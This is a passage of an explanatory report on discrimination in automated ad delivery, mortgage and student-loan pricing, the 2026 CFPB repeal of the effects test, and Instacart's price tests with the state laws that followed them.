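Court oversight of VRS was due to end on June 27, 2026, and it isn't clear whether Meta has kept the system running. Austin's page includes a promise to post the reviewer's reports on an ongoing basis, but its latest update is from December 2023. Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), a log for software developers that runs to November 5, mentions no change to VRS, but it might not record one, since it mainly covers what advertisers' software can request.

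Meta still has the special category for housing, job and financial ads that used to switch the system on. According to *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026), Meta's automated audience tool is on by default for new ads in this category from July 29, unless the advertiser narrows the audience. This confirms that Meta still treats these ads separately, but it doesn't confirm that Meta still corrects who sees them.

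On June 22, five days before the oversight was due to end, Meta stopped reporting ad audiences by the media markets that auditors had used to infer race. It switched to markets defined by another company, Comscore, so outsiders who want to repeat the tests will have to build new audiences to fit those boundaries.

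## Interest rates on American mortgages

Most American mortgage lenders must report their applicants' race and ethnicity to the government, whereas researchers who audited Facebook had to infer viewers' race from where they lived. Until 2018 the lenders' reports left out credit scores, as Popick (2022) notes in *Did Minority Applicants Experience Worse Lending Outcomes in the Mortgage Market?*, so the reports alone couldn't establish whether a Black borrower paid a higher rate because the loan was riskier. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, avoided this problem by studying loans on which the lender bears almost none of the risk.

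### The pricing grid

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, bundle them into securities and guarantee investors against default. They charge lenders a guarantee fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. The companies publish these fees in a grid with 72 cells. Lenders usually pass the fee on to borrowers through the interest rate.

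A borrower's rate therefore has three parts: the market rate at the time, the fee from the grid, and whatever the lender adds. The rates of two borrowers in the same cell in the same month should differ only in what the lender adds. The lender does keep one risk, because Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac can return a loan with false or missing paperwork, but they have rarely done so with loans made after 2008.

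The researchers linked the government reports to other records of loan terms and credit scores. They used about 3.6 million 30-year fixed-rate loans from 2009 to 2015 to estimate

interest rate = α × minority + cell effect + month effect + error,

where "minority" is 1 for a Black or Hispanic borrower and 0 for anyone else. The number α is the gap that remains after allowing for the cell and the month. It came to 7.9 basis points on loans to buy a home and 3.6 on loans to refinance one. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

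The average loan in the study was $234,000, at an interest rate of 4.5 percent. Over 30 years, the monthly payment on such a loan is $1,185.64. Adding the 7.9-basis-point gap raises it to $1,196.65, about $11 more a month, or almost $4,000 over the full term. Lenders made an average profit of about 50 basis points per loan, so the gap would increase their profit on a home purchase loan by about 16 percent.

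Bartlett and colleagues estimate the national cost to Black and Hispanic borrowers at $765 million a year. They assumed that these borrowers owed 17.3 percent of the country's $9.5 trillion in mortgage debt, and that three-quarters of the debt was refinanced loans. The estimate applies interest rate gaps from one part of the market to all American mortgages, so it is much rougher than the gaps themselves.

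### The changing result on online lenders

The study also looked separately at online lenders, whose staff don't meet applicants. The conclusion about them changed from version to version.

| Version | Estimated gap at online lenders | How the researchers described it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 draft | 8 basis points on purchase loans | The same as at traditional lenders |
| April 2019 slides | 5.3 on purchase loans, 2.0 on refinancing | Almost as large as at traditional lenders |
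| June 2019 working paper | 5.3 on purchase loans, 2.0 on refinancing | About 40 percent smaller |
| 2022 journal article | Not given in the abstract | Similar on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, smaller on some federally insured loans |

The first row comes from a 2018 draft by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, and the second from slides they presented in April 2019. The estimates for online lenders were nearly the same in the slides and the working paper, but the descriptions differed. The slides' description also covered a broader group of lenders that used algorithms, whose gaps were 6.8 and 2.5 basis points.

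The last row is from the version that Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* under the same title. They also lowered their estimate of the national cost to "over $450 million" a year. The 40 percent figure described loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and in the published article they found similar gaps on those loans at online and traditional lenders. The working paper is therefore weak evidence that algorithms reduce discrimination in mortgage pricing.

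### Borrowers who shop around less

If default risk can't explain the gap, one possible explanation is Bartlett and colleagues' suggestion that lenders charge more to people who compare fewer offers or live where few lenders compete. If Black and Hispanic borrowers are more often in either position, that position would serve as a proxy for race, as reluctance to switch could in insurance.

Some of the results fit this explanation. The gap was smaller on refinanced loans, and people who refinance have been through the process before and are usually in less of a hurry than someone bidding on a house. In the 2022 article, the gaps were especially large in neighborhoods with a high minority share. The gap shrank from 2009 to 2015, as applying online became easier, although the researchers couldn't show that easier shopping was the cause.

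But the researchers did not observe any lender's algorithm, and their data didn't record how many lenders each borrower had contacted. People may have set the rates by region, or borrowers offered the same terms may have chosen differently. So it doesn't follow, as the researchers reasoned in the slides, that the algorithms must be building discrimination into the prices because online lenders can't see their customers. In the working paper, they were more cautious and left the mechanism to later research.

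The researchers also compared borrowers who used the same lender in the same county, in case some lenders or places had higher costs. The gaps fell to 5.2 basis points for purchases and 2.0 for refinancing. This comparison removes any markup that a lender charges throughout a county, so it may exclude some of the pricing they suspected. In one case they cite, the Justice Department alleged that Sage Bank had set higher target prices for loan officers who mainly served Black and Hispanic borrowers, and the bank agreed to pay $1,175,000.

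The law is stricter for mortgages than for tutoring. A mortgage lender may try to earn more from customers who don't shop around, but if the practice causes a racial disparity, courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (2008), a federal court in Massachusetts rejected the argument that "market forces" justified such a disparity. After the 2026 change in credit law, borrowers without evidence of intent to discriminate would have to rely on the Fair Housing Act.

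Bartlett and colleagues used these rulings to propose a test for proxies. Suppose a lender uses an applicant's high school to estimate hidden wealth. The lender would have to show that the school predicts wealth or some other basic cause of default, and that it no longer predicts race after controlling for wealth. A variable that predicts only whether someone will compare offers would fail, because it isn't evidence of ability to repay.

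### Points paid upfront

The interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. Borrowers can lower their rate by buying discount points upfront, each costing 1 percent of the loan. They can also accept a higher rate in exchange for a credit toward their closing costs. If Black and Hispanic borrowers have less cash and choose the credit more often, they will pay higher rates on average even where lenders offer everyone the same terms.

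*Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, by the Federal Reserve economists Bhutta and Hizmo (2020), is the strongest challenge to the study. It uses records of both the rate and the points for about 158,000 home purchase loans from 2014 and 2015. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) had insured these loans, so lenders again bore little default risk.

Black and Hispanic borrowers had rates 2 to 3 basis points higher than similar white borrowers at the same lender. But Black borrowers paid about 0.08 points less upfront and Hispanic borrowers about 0.04 points less, or $160 and $80 on a $200,000 loan. Among borrowers with the same rate, the three groups paid almost the same points on average. Bhutta and Hizmo concluded that the groups faced the same prices and chose different combinations of rates and points. They criticized Bartlett and colleagues for drawing conclusions about discrimination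 without data on points.

Lenders still earned slightly more from Black borrowers, about $130 on a typical loan. Investors pay more for a mortgage with a higher rate, and lenders passed only part of this extra money on to the borrower. A lender that wants more revenue therefore has a reason to encourage borrowers to take a higher rate and pay less upfront. Encouraging Black borrowers to do this more than white borrowers would be price steering. Bhutta and Hizmo couldn't rule this out, but thought differences in borrowers' cash or preferences were a more likely explanation.

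Their main comparisons were also limited to loans from the same lender, so they don't capture the cost of ending up with a more expensive lender. When the researchers dropped this restriction, the differences in revenue grew.

Bartlett and colleagues had tried to test for points indirectly by looking at buyers with large debts besides the mortgage who had borrowed exactly 80 percent of the home's value, the most they could borrow without buying mortgage insurance. These buyers had probably spent their cash on the down payment and had none left for points. If points explained the gap, it should have shrunk in this group, but it rose to 8.7 basis points. This is evidence that points don't explain the gap, though some of those buyers may have had plenty of cash and chosen 80 percent just to avoid the insurance.

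### Comparing menus

Zhang and Willen (2021), in *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*, argued that even data on points may not settle the dispute. Researchers see the combination each borrower chose, but not the menu of offers the borrower chose from. In a hypothetical example, half of the borrowers in each racial group get a good menu and half get a poor one:

| | Rate if the borrower pays one point | Rate if the borrower pays no points |
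|---|---|---|
| Good menu | 4.00% | 4.25% |
| Poor menu | 4.25% | 4.50% |

Suppose lenders treat Black and white borrowers equally, but every white borrower pays a point to lower the rate and no Black borrower does. A researcher who compares borrowers with a 4.25 percent rate will wrongly conclude that lenders overcharged the white borrowers, who paid a point more. The comparison matches white borrowers who were offered a poor menu of rates and points with Black borrowers who were offered a good one. The same error can hide real discrimination against Black borrowers.

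According to Zhang and Willen, later versions of the study by Bartlett and colleagues did account for points, but used methods open to this kind of error. So did Bhutta and Hizmo's comparison.

Their own method starts from the premise that any borrower, whatever their tastes, would prefer a loan with both a lower rate and fewer points. It then tests whether two groups with equal menus could have made the choices in the data, whatever their preferences. If they couldn't have, it calculates the smallest average increase in rates that minority borrowers would accept in exchange for white borrowers' menus.

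In loans from 2018 and 2019 that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards, this minimum was 1.7 basis points for Black borrowers and 1.5 for Hispanic borrowers. On the $234,000 loan, 1.7 basis points is about $2.40 a month. The researchers compared people who used the same lender in the same county. They suggest that lenders may offer discounts more readily to creditworthy white borrowers who negotiate. They detected no difference on FHA loans, which agrees with Bhutta and Hizmo's findings.

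The evidence that lenders made unequal offers is therefore fairly good for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The estimate of 7.9 basis points may partly reflect borrowers' choices about discount points. The estimate of 1.7 basis points is a minimum from later years and excludes any extra cost of using a more expensive lender.

### Approvals

Bartlett and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for income and other factors, lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants more often, by 9.6 percentage points for purchases and 7.3 for refinancing. They estimated that discrimination caused between 740,000 and 1.3 million rejections from 2009 to 2015. At online lenders, a raw gap of about 5 points disappeared after the same adjustments.

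One would expect this from software that optimizes for profit. When someone else bears the default risk, a lender loses money by rejecting an acceptable applicant and makes money by charging that applicant more. Optimizing for profit could therefore produce equal approvals but unequal prices.

But these results are less reliable than those on interest rates. The researchers didn't have rejected applicants' own credit scores, so they used figures for the surrounding census tract, an area of about 1,600 households. If minority applicants had lower scores than their neighbors, the method would count some justified rejections as discrimination. The researchers called the results preliminary.

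Newer software can still treat applicants unequally. In *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues tested four small language models on thousands of real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. They gave each model every application twice, once with the minority share and relative income of the actual neighborhood and once with those of a mostly white neighborhood with a similar relative income. Three of the four models denied the version with the actual neighborhood significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where one model denied 54.7 percent of applications with the actual neighborhood's data and 34.0 percent of the same applications with the white neighborhood's data.

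A system can respond to a racial proxy without being told to raise revenue, as these models did. Telling them to ignore the neighborhood's racial makeup didn't consistently help. The prompt stated the neighborhood's minority share, which made the proxy unusually easy to use. The models were also much less capable than the best current ones, and the study measured approvals, not prices.

### A test based on profits

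The best recent evidence on automated pricing concerns personal loans. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) gives the full results of the audit that Goel described. The platform used software for every approval and pricing decision, and it set a higher target return on a loan when the borrower's estimated risk was higher.

The researchers compared the loans' actual returns. If a lender charges one group more than its risk justifies, loans to that group should be more profitable. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 percent a year, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 percent for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women returned 9.1 percent and loans to men 8.3 percent.

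One would expect the opposite if the platform had charged Black borrowers more because they shopped around less. The researchers also estimated returns as if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer, and the same groups still had the lowest returns. They attribute the differences at least partly to errors in estimating risk. The platform withheld its risk scores, so they built their own model from its data. That model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. The larger error in Black borrowers' favor could still hide a small markup.

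These results come from one company, and the platform inferred borrowers' race and gender from their names. They show that an automated lender can produce a pricing gap without looking for customers who will pay more, but they don't show how mortgage lenders set prices. Adding race and gender to the risk model corrected its errors. In a simulation, it also raised average rates by 0.8 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men. Fair lending law prohibits the platform from using such a model.

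## A student lender's use of college default rates

Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell investigated Earnest Operations, a private student lender in Oakland, California. The personal loan platform in that study chose to share its records with researchers, but Campbell can demand a company's documents under the state's Consumer Protection Act. In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and change how it evaluates applicants.

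The terms are in the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement that the two sides filed in court instead of a lawsuit. Earnest denied the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

### How a college's default rate affects an applicant's score

Earnest refinances student loans by paying off a borrower's existing loans and replacing them with a new one. Its software scored each applicant and used the score to recommend whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate. Until September 13, 2017, part of the refinancing score came from the *Cohort Default Rate* of the applicant's college. The US Department of Education calculates this average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. It is the same for everyone who attended the college, whatever their own income or payment record.

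Suppose a lender has 200 applicants with the same income, debts and payment history, and gives each of them 80 points. It then subtracts one point for each percentage point of the default rate at the applicant's college. Applicants with at least 70 points pay 5 percent interest, and the rest pay 6 percent.

| College | Default rate | Score | Interest rate | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
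| North | 4% | 76 | 5% | 10 | 90 |
| South | 12% | 68 | 6% | 60 | 40 |

Of the 70 Black applicants, 60 (86 percent) pay the higher rate, compared with 40 of the 130 white applicants (31 percent). On a ten-year loan of $50,000, the higher rate adds about $25 a month. The formula doesn't include race, and applicants from the same college pay the same rate. The gap arises because Black and white applicants tended to attend different colleges, just as the gap in the two-ZIP-code example came from where people lived.

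A college's average default rate can also misstate an individual borrower's risk. Suppose half of South's borrowers graduated and 4 percent of them default, while the other half dropped out and 20 percent of them default. A graduate of South is then no riskier than the average borrower from North, but pays more because other students dropped out. The lender could fix this by asking applicants whether they graduated.

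A college's default rate might still help predict whether an applicant will repay, for example if it is related to future earnings. To pass Bartlett and colleagues' test for proxies, the lender would have to prove this and rule out any remaining link to race. The settlement reports no such analysis by either side. It alleges that the default rate was more likely to count against Black and Hispanic applicants than against white ones, in both approvals and loan terms, but gives no figures.

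Earnest's refinancing model was a scorecard, though the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) describes the case as one about artificial intelligence. People picked the scorecard's variables and weights, including the college default rate, because they expected them to predict default. The settlement doesn't allege that Earnest chose the college default rate because of race, or that Earnest was looking for customers who would tolerate a higher price.

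### Overrides and immigration status

The settlement also covers manual decisions by Earnest's underwriters, the employees who evaluate applications. Until 2018 they could overrule the software on approvals and prices, although written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve exceptions. A five-page appendix listed factors to consider but didn't explain how to weigh them. An underwriter could, for example, give a discount to someone with a job at a top law firm even if that person's score called for a higher rate. According to the attorney general, some applicants with similar finances got different results.

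In 2019 Earnest began offering new student loans as well as refinancing. The attorney general alleges that Earnest designed the model for the new loans at least partly to reproduce its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the model may have repeated the underwriters' preferences after underwriters stopped making the decisions.

Earnest's rule on immigration status was simpler. Until June 30, 2023, it automatically denied any applicant who didn't have at least a green card, which gives permanent residence, before assessing their ability to repay. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination by national origin, and immigration status is an obvious proxy for that. The attorney general alleged that the use of college default rates had resulted in a disparity, but alleged only that the immigration rule created "a risk of a disparate outcome".

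### What Earnest agreed to do

Earnest may not use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in any current or future model. The ban on rank goes further than the allegations, which mention rank as an input but don't claim that it caused a racial disparity. Earnest must also end the automatic denials based on immigration status.

Earnest has to test its lending models and automatic denial rules every year for compliance with fair lending law. It also has to test them after certain events, such as an update to a model or a credible complaint from an employee. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact.

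Earnest must keep a list of its models, with the data used to train each one and the dates it was in use. For each application, it must record the inputs, the model's prediction, the price it offered and, if it made the loan, whether the borrower fell behind or defaulted. Researchers used similar records to compare how profitable personal loans to different groups were. Earnest must also report to the attorney general on its compliance, including annually for three years after its first report, and must supply raw data on Massachusetts customers on request.

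Unlike Meta's settlement over housing ads, this one sets no numerical limit on disparities. It requires the models to comply with antidiscrimination and consumer protection law, so whether a model passes depends partly on the law in force at the time.

### What an investigator can find that an auditor can't

An outside auditor could in principle have sent Earnest pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's college, although submitting false loan applications may be illegal. Different offers would have shown that the college mattered, but not whether the cause was the default rate, the college's rank or an underwriter. An audit also tests only the system a company is running at the time, and Earnest had stopped using the default rate almost eight years before the settlement.

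The attorney general's office could examine old models and internal messages. In some of the messages, Earnest employees discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that underwriters were misapplying adjustments. The office also alleged that Earnest had ignored one of its own safeguards. The compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met the company's fair lending policy, but never did.

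Applicants would have had trouble discovering the problem. Federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a denial, but Earnest's employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions omitted college variables that the models used. If the real reason was missing, employees picked another one. The letter could then mislead an applicant whose college had lowered their score.

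Earnest had no practice for recording why underwriters made exceptions, and an investigator can't recover reasons that were never written down. The attorney general also agreed not to disclose Earnest's confidential information. Outsiders therefore can't check the alleged racial disparity, whereas anyone can reanalyze the data that Imana and colleagues published from their tests of Facebook.

### The effects test from 1977 to 2026

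The attorney general alleged that each use of college default rates violated ECOA, a federal law, and therefore the state's Consumer Protection Act too. Earnest's intent didn't matter under the *effects test*, the name for disparate impact in American credit law.

In 1977, the Federal Reserve Board added the effects test to Regulation B, which implements ECOA. A lender could justify a practice with a disparate impact by showing that the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. Predicting default is clearly a legitimate need, so a court would have had to decide whether Earnest could predict it as well from other information. Earnest kept lending after it stopped using the variable, which suggests that it could manage without the variable, but the settlement doesn't show whether its predictions got worse.

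In April 2025, less than three months before the settlement, President Trump issued an executive order that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took over Regulation B in 2011, proposed removing the regulation's effects test. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

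The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) came out on April 22 and took effect on July 21. It states that ECOA doesn't support disparate impact claims, but it still bans the intentional use of proxies.

### The argument over what Congress meant

ECOA makes it illegal to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB argues that this wording covers only disparate treatment. When the Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under other laws, it has emphasized phrases about effects that ECOA lacks, such as "otherwise adversely affect" in the main employment discrimination law.

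The CFPB's best evidence is the law on age discrimination in employment. One provision of that law has this kind of wording, and another simply bans discrimination. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the first provision but not the second. The CFPB says ECOA resembles the second.

The Federal Reserve Board had justified the effects test using congressional committee reports rather than the text of the statute. The CFPB considers this inadequate because Congress enacts statutes, not committee reports. It also argues that the effects test encourages lenders to consider race, since a lender that fears liability for unequal results has to examine those results by race and may change its policies to balance them. The CFPB thinks this could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It adds that lenders may avoid new methods,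 including AI models that could expand access to credit, because they can't be sure how each group will fare.

Critics respond that Congress was following *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in employment. The Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in that decision, which the National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) argues refers to effects. A 1976 Senate report on ECOA also said that courts could "look at the effects of a creditor's practices", and named *Griggs* as a guide. Some supporters of the new rule object that Congress had already written the ban on discrimination in 1974, but that law covered only sex and marital status. Congress added race when it reenacted the whole law in 1976, the same year as the Senate report.

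The critics' strongest precedent is *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The decision covered a section on mortgages and other real estate transactions that, like ECOA, bans discrimination without mentioning effects. The CFPB answers that a closely related section of the housing law does mention effects, and that the law's exemption for property appraisers would be unnecessary if it covered only intentional discrimination.

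Critics find a similar clue in ECOA, which requires courts setting punitive damages to consider how far a violation was "intentional". This implies that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB thinks the word may distinguish degrees of intent, such as deliberate and reckless conduct. The clause doesn't settle the dispute, because a lender could also violate ECOA unintentionally by sending a defective denial notice.

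Critics also point out that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination. They say intent is especially hard to prove when software makes the decision, and that the CFPB gave no examples of lenders using race to avoid liability. The CFPB replies that policy concerns can't override the statute.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts have said it does, although the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more appeals courts have assumed it does without deciding. The CFPB cites *Loper Bright* (2024), which held that judges must interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it unclear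 whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

### The lawsuits and the remaining protections

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued the CFPB in federal court in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. According to NCLC, the Alliance argues in its complaint that the rule conflicts with ECOA, that the CFPB failed to analyze costs and benefits properly, and that the CFPB's acting director lacked the authority to issue it. The Alliance didn't ask the court to suspend the rule during the case.

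On October 29, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit, in Massachusetts, which Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described as widening an ongoing legal battle. Rouzer explains that they are also challenging new limits on credit programs for disadvantaged groups and the narrowing of a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. Neither court appears to have ruled by early December.

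Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate impact regulation, but that would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*. The act doesn't cover ordinary student loans, so student borrowers who can't prove intent have to rely on state law unless a court rejects the CFPB's reading of ECOA.

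Every state except Mississippi has some law against credit discrimination, but not all of these laws clearly cover disparate impact. NCLC lists Massachusetts among the states with strong protections, along with California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that lending decisions with a disparate impact may violate state law.

Massachusetts would now find it harder to argue that Earnest's use of default rates violated ECOA. But the state also alleged that the practice was unfair and deceptive under its own law, which the CFPB can't reinterpret. Federal law still requires lenders to give accurate reasons for a denial, so a lender with Earnest's drop-down menu could still be breaking the law.

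Some evidence of discrimination may become harder to get. In May 2026 the CFPB removed prices and reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report on small business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. An investigator could still demand this information from a particular lender, but would have less data for deciding which lenders to investigate.

### How a repeal can change a model's behavior

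Suppose a student lender tells its software to choose the most profitable lending model the law allows. One model uses college default rates and earns $10.2 million a year. Another leaves them out, earns $10 million, and has a much smaller racial gap. Under the effects test, the lender's lawyers might have ruled out the first model because the second met the same business need almost as well.

If the lawyers accept the CFPB's new reading and remove that constraint, the software will switch to the first model. The lender's objective won't have changed, and nobody there will have decided to charge Black borrowers more. If the lawyers keep the constraint only for Massachusetts, the same applicant could get a different interest rate after moving to another state.

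The ban on intentional proxies might not apply even if the lender had tested the first model and knew about the gap. The lender could say that it used default rates only to predict repayment, much as the employer in *Hazen Paper* fired a man over his pension and not his age. Commenters asked the CFPB to clarify whether statistical disparities alone could prove disparate treatment, but the agency left that question to the courts.

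Many lenders may be more cautious than this. An anonymous commenter told the CFPB that banks' compliance programs would probably change little, because states and private plaintiffs could still bring disparate impact claims. The federal rule could also change again. Jesse Van Tol, who leads the National Community Reinvestment Coalition, said in American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* that discrimination would be harder to prove "at least during the Trump administration". Software that maximizes profit under the current rules won't account for a future change unless someone includes that risk in its instructions.

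A lender can instead adopt its own constraint, such as requiring a search for less discriminatory models, and keep it when the law changes. Earnest's settlement similarly bans college default rates and rankings by name, so Earnest has to follow that ban whatever happens to the effects test. The settlement's testing requirements, however, refer to fair lending law, including Regulation B, so they may now be less strict under federal law.

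## Instacart's price tests and the bans on personalized pricing

While the federal government was loosening credit rules, several American states and cities began restricting personalized pricing in shops. An investigation of Instacart, an app for ordering groceries from local supermarkets, had drawn legislators' attention to the practice in December 2025.

### Identical baskets at the same time

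In September 2025, investigators from Consumer Reports, the think tank Groundwork Collaborative and the news organization More Perfect Union had 437 volunteers shop on Instacart in five sessions, four by video call and one in a conference room. Everyone in a session chose the same store, put the same 18 to 20 items in a basket, and sent in screenshots without buying anything. Many screenshots were incomplete or showed the wrong product, so the results in Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) are based on screenshots from 193 volunteers, covering three Safeway and two Target stores.

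About three quarters of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Totals for whole baskets differed by about 7 percent. In a smaller check in November, 88 volunteers looked up two products at 15 retailers and found similar differences at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts.

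Unlike Hannak and colleagues in their audit of shopping sites, the investigators didn't run duplicate accounts to check for noise. But noise is an unlikely explanation for the price differences, because nearly all the shoppers at a store fell into a few groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item.

The groups may also reflect how the tests were designed. Instacart's pricing software came from Eversight, a company it bought in 2022. Instacart's website described the small price changes as creating an "orthogonal array" of data, a statistical term for a type of experimental plan. In a pricing test, each group would get a different preset mix of high and low prices, so that a few groups would be enough to estimate the effect of each price. Such a plan would explain why one shopper with the cheapest basket saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

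### Who saw the higher prices

The investigators compared prices by age, race, gender and income, and found only small differences, none of them statistically significant. This fits Instacart's account. The company replied that it had assigned customers to groups at random within each store and product category, and that neither it nor the retailers used personal information to set item prices.

The study can't confirm this. With 193 volunteers in five sessions, it could easily have missed a small demographic gap, and the investigators recorded shopping history only for the Target tests. Duplicate accounts would have helped, because two new accounts with the same details landing in different groups would have been good evidence of random assignment.

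*Same Cart Different Price* (Gardner and Gedye, 2026), a slide presentation on the investigation, points out that Eversight's patents mention age, income, purchase history and dividing customers into "subpopulations". Instacart said the patents used broad language to keep its options open. The patents are evidence of what the company thought it might build, but not of what it did in these tests.

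The slides also dispute Instacart's statement that most customers see the standard price, on the grounds that 92 percent of shoppers paid more than the lowest price. That figure comes from one Safeway in Seattle. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, nearly 63 percent of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals. The lowest price also isn't necessarily the standard price. In Seattle, 62 percent of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of Wheat Thins, $4.89, which could have been the standard price.

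### The $1,200 estimate

The investigators estimated that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. They started from Instacart's estimate that groceries cost $363 per person per month, or $17,424 a year for four people. Seven percent of that is about $1,220.

Instacart called the estimate "completely wrong". It objected that the investigators had chosen an atypical basket and had extrapolated the results of short tests to a whole year.

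The objection about time is strong. At the five stores, the highest basket total listed was 4.5 to 8.4 percent above the lowest, so the $1,200 is roughly the difference between a household that always gets the most expensive basket and one that always gets the cheapest. Suppose a coin flip decides each week whether a household's basket costs $100 or $107. Always paying the higher price would cost $364 a year more than always paying the lower one, but a household whose price changes at random will rarely end up more than about $50 above or below the average yearly total. The $1,200 would be realistic only if customers stayed in the same group for a long time, and Instacart didn't say how long its tests lasted.

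### From a random test to a personalized price

Instacart advertised that Eversight could raise a store's sales by 1 to 3 percent and the profit on each additional sale by 2 to 5 percent. The Associated Press's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reported that the tests were meant to help retailers learn what customers would pay.

The economist Albrecht (2025), in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination*, argues that critics confused random tests with price discrimination. A seller assigns prices at random because it doesn't know how many people would buy at each price, not in response to anyone's willingness to pay.

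That description of the test is fair, but the test also produces the information needed for price discrimination. The seller in the two-ZIP-code example also began by trying both prices in both places, much as travel sites run split tests.

Dubé and Misra (2023), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, ran pricing experiments with ZipRecruiter, a website where employers advertise jobs. They first showed new customers randomly chosen monthly prices. Then they used machine learning to relate customers' responses to the facts they had given when signing up. Finally, they tested personalized prices on a new set of customers.

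Instacart says its tests measured price sensitivity only "at a macro level", to guide prices for all customers. A product can still serve as a proxy for a group of people. Suppose most buyers of a brand of rice belong to one ethnic group, and a test shows that buyers keep buying it when the price rises. A retailer that raises the price for everyone will take most of the extra money from that group, without using any data about individuals.

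### How the tests ended

The investigators published their findings on December 9, 2025. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, at least 12 members of Congress wrote to Instacart or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over the next two weeks, and Reuters reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. On December 22, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately.

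Instacart had said that retailers control their own prices on the app, but Target told the investigators that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices and added a markup, and that it had been testing how large the markup should be. It said those tests had ended.

Retailers and food brands can still use Instacart to test discounts and promotions. Instacart promised in its 2026 pricing principles never to use personal information to set item prices, membership prices or fees, but said it would keep offering personalized coupons.

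In January 2026, New York's attorney general wrote to Instacart about a state law, in force since November 2025, that requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices. She said Instacart had "buried" its disclosures on a page that customers could reach only through the fine print.

### The state and city laws

The new laws do more than require disclosure. In July 2026 the law firm Skadden (2026) counted more than 50 bills on personalized pricing pending in 26 states. The table lists the main measures passed by early December.

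| Place | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | In force since October 1, 2026 | Untaxed food from large grocery stores and delivery services |
| Connecticut | In force since October 1, 2026 | Goods from retailers, and food delivery services |
| New Jersey | Mostly in force from August 1, 2027 | Groceries |
| Seattle | Signed in October 2026 | Grocery stores, in the version proposed in August |
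| New York City | Council passed it on November 12, 2026 | Retailers and other businesses |
| New York State | Legislature passed it in June 2026, unsigned in mid-November | Similar to the city's bill |

Maryland's law was the first. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026) explains that the law bars delivery services and stores of at least 15,000 square feet from using personal data to charge someone a higher price for food. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and must first give the company 45 days to fix the violation.

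Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-64* (2026) covers retail goods in general, exempts insurers and banks, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Businesses that the ban doesn't cover, such as sellers of online services, may still use personal data to raise prices if they display a notice saying so.

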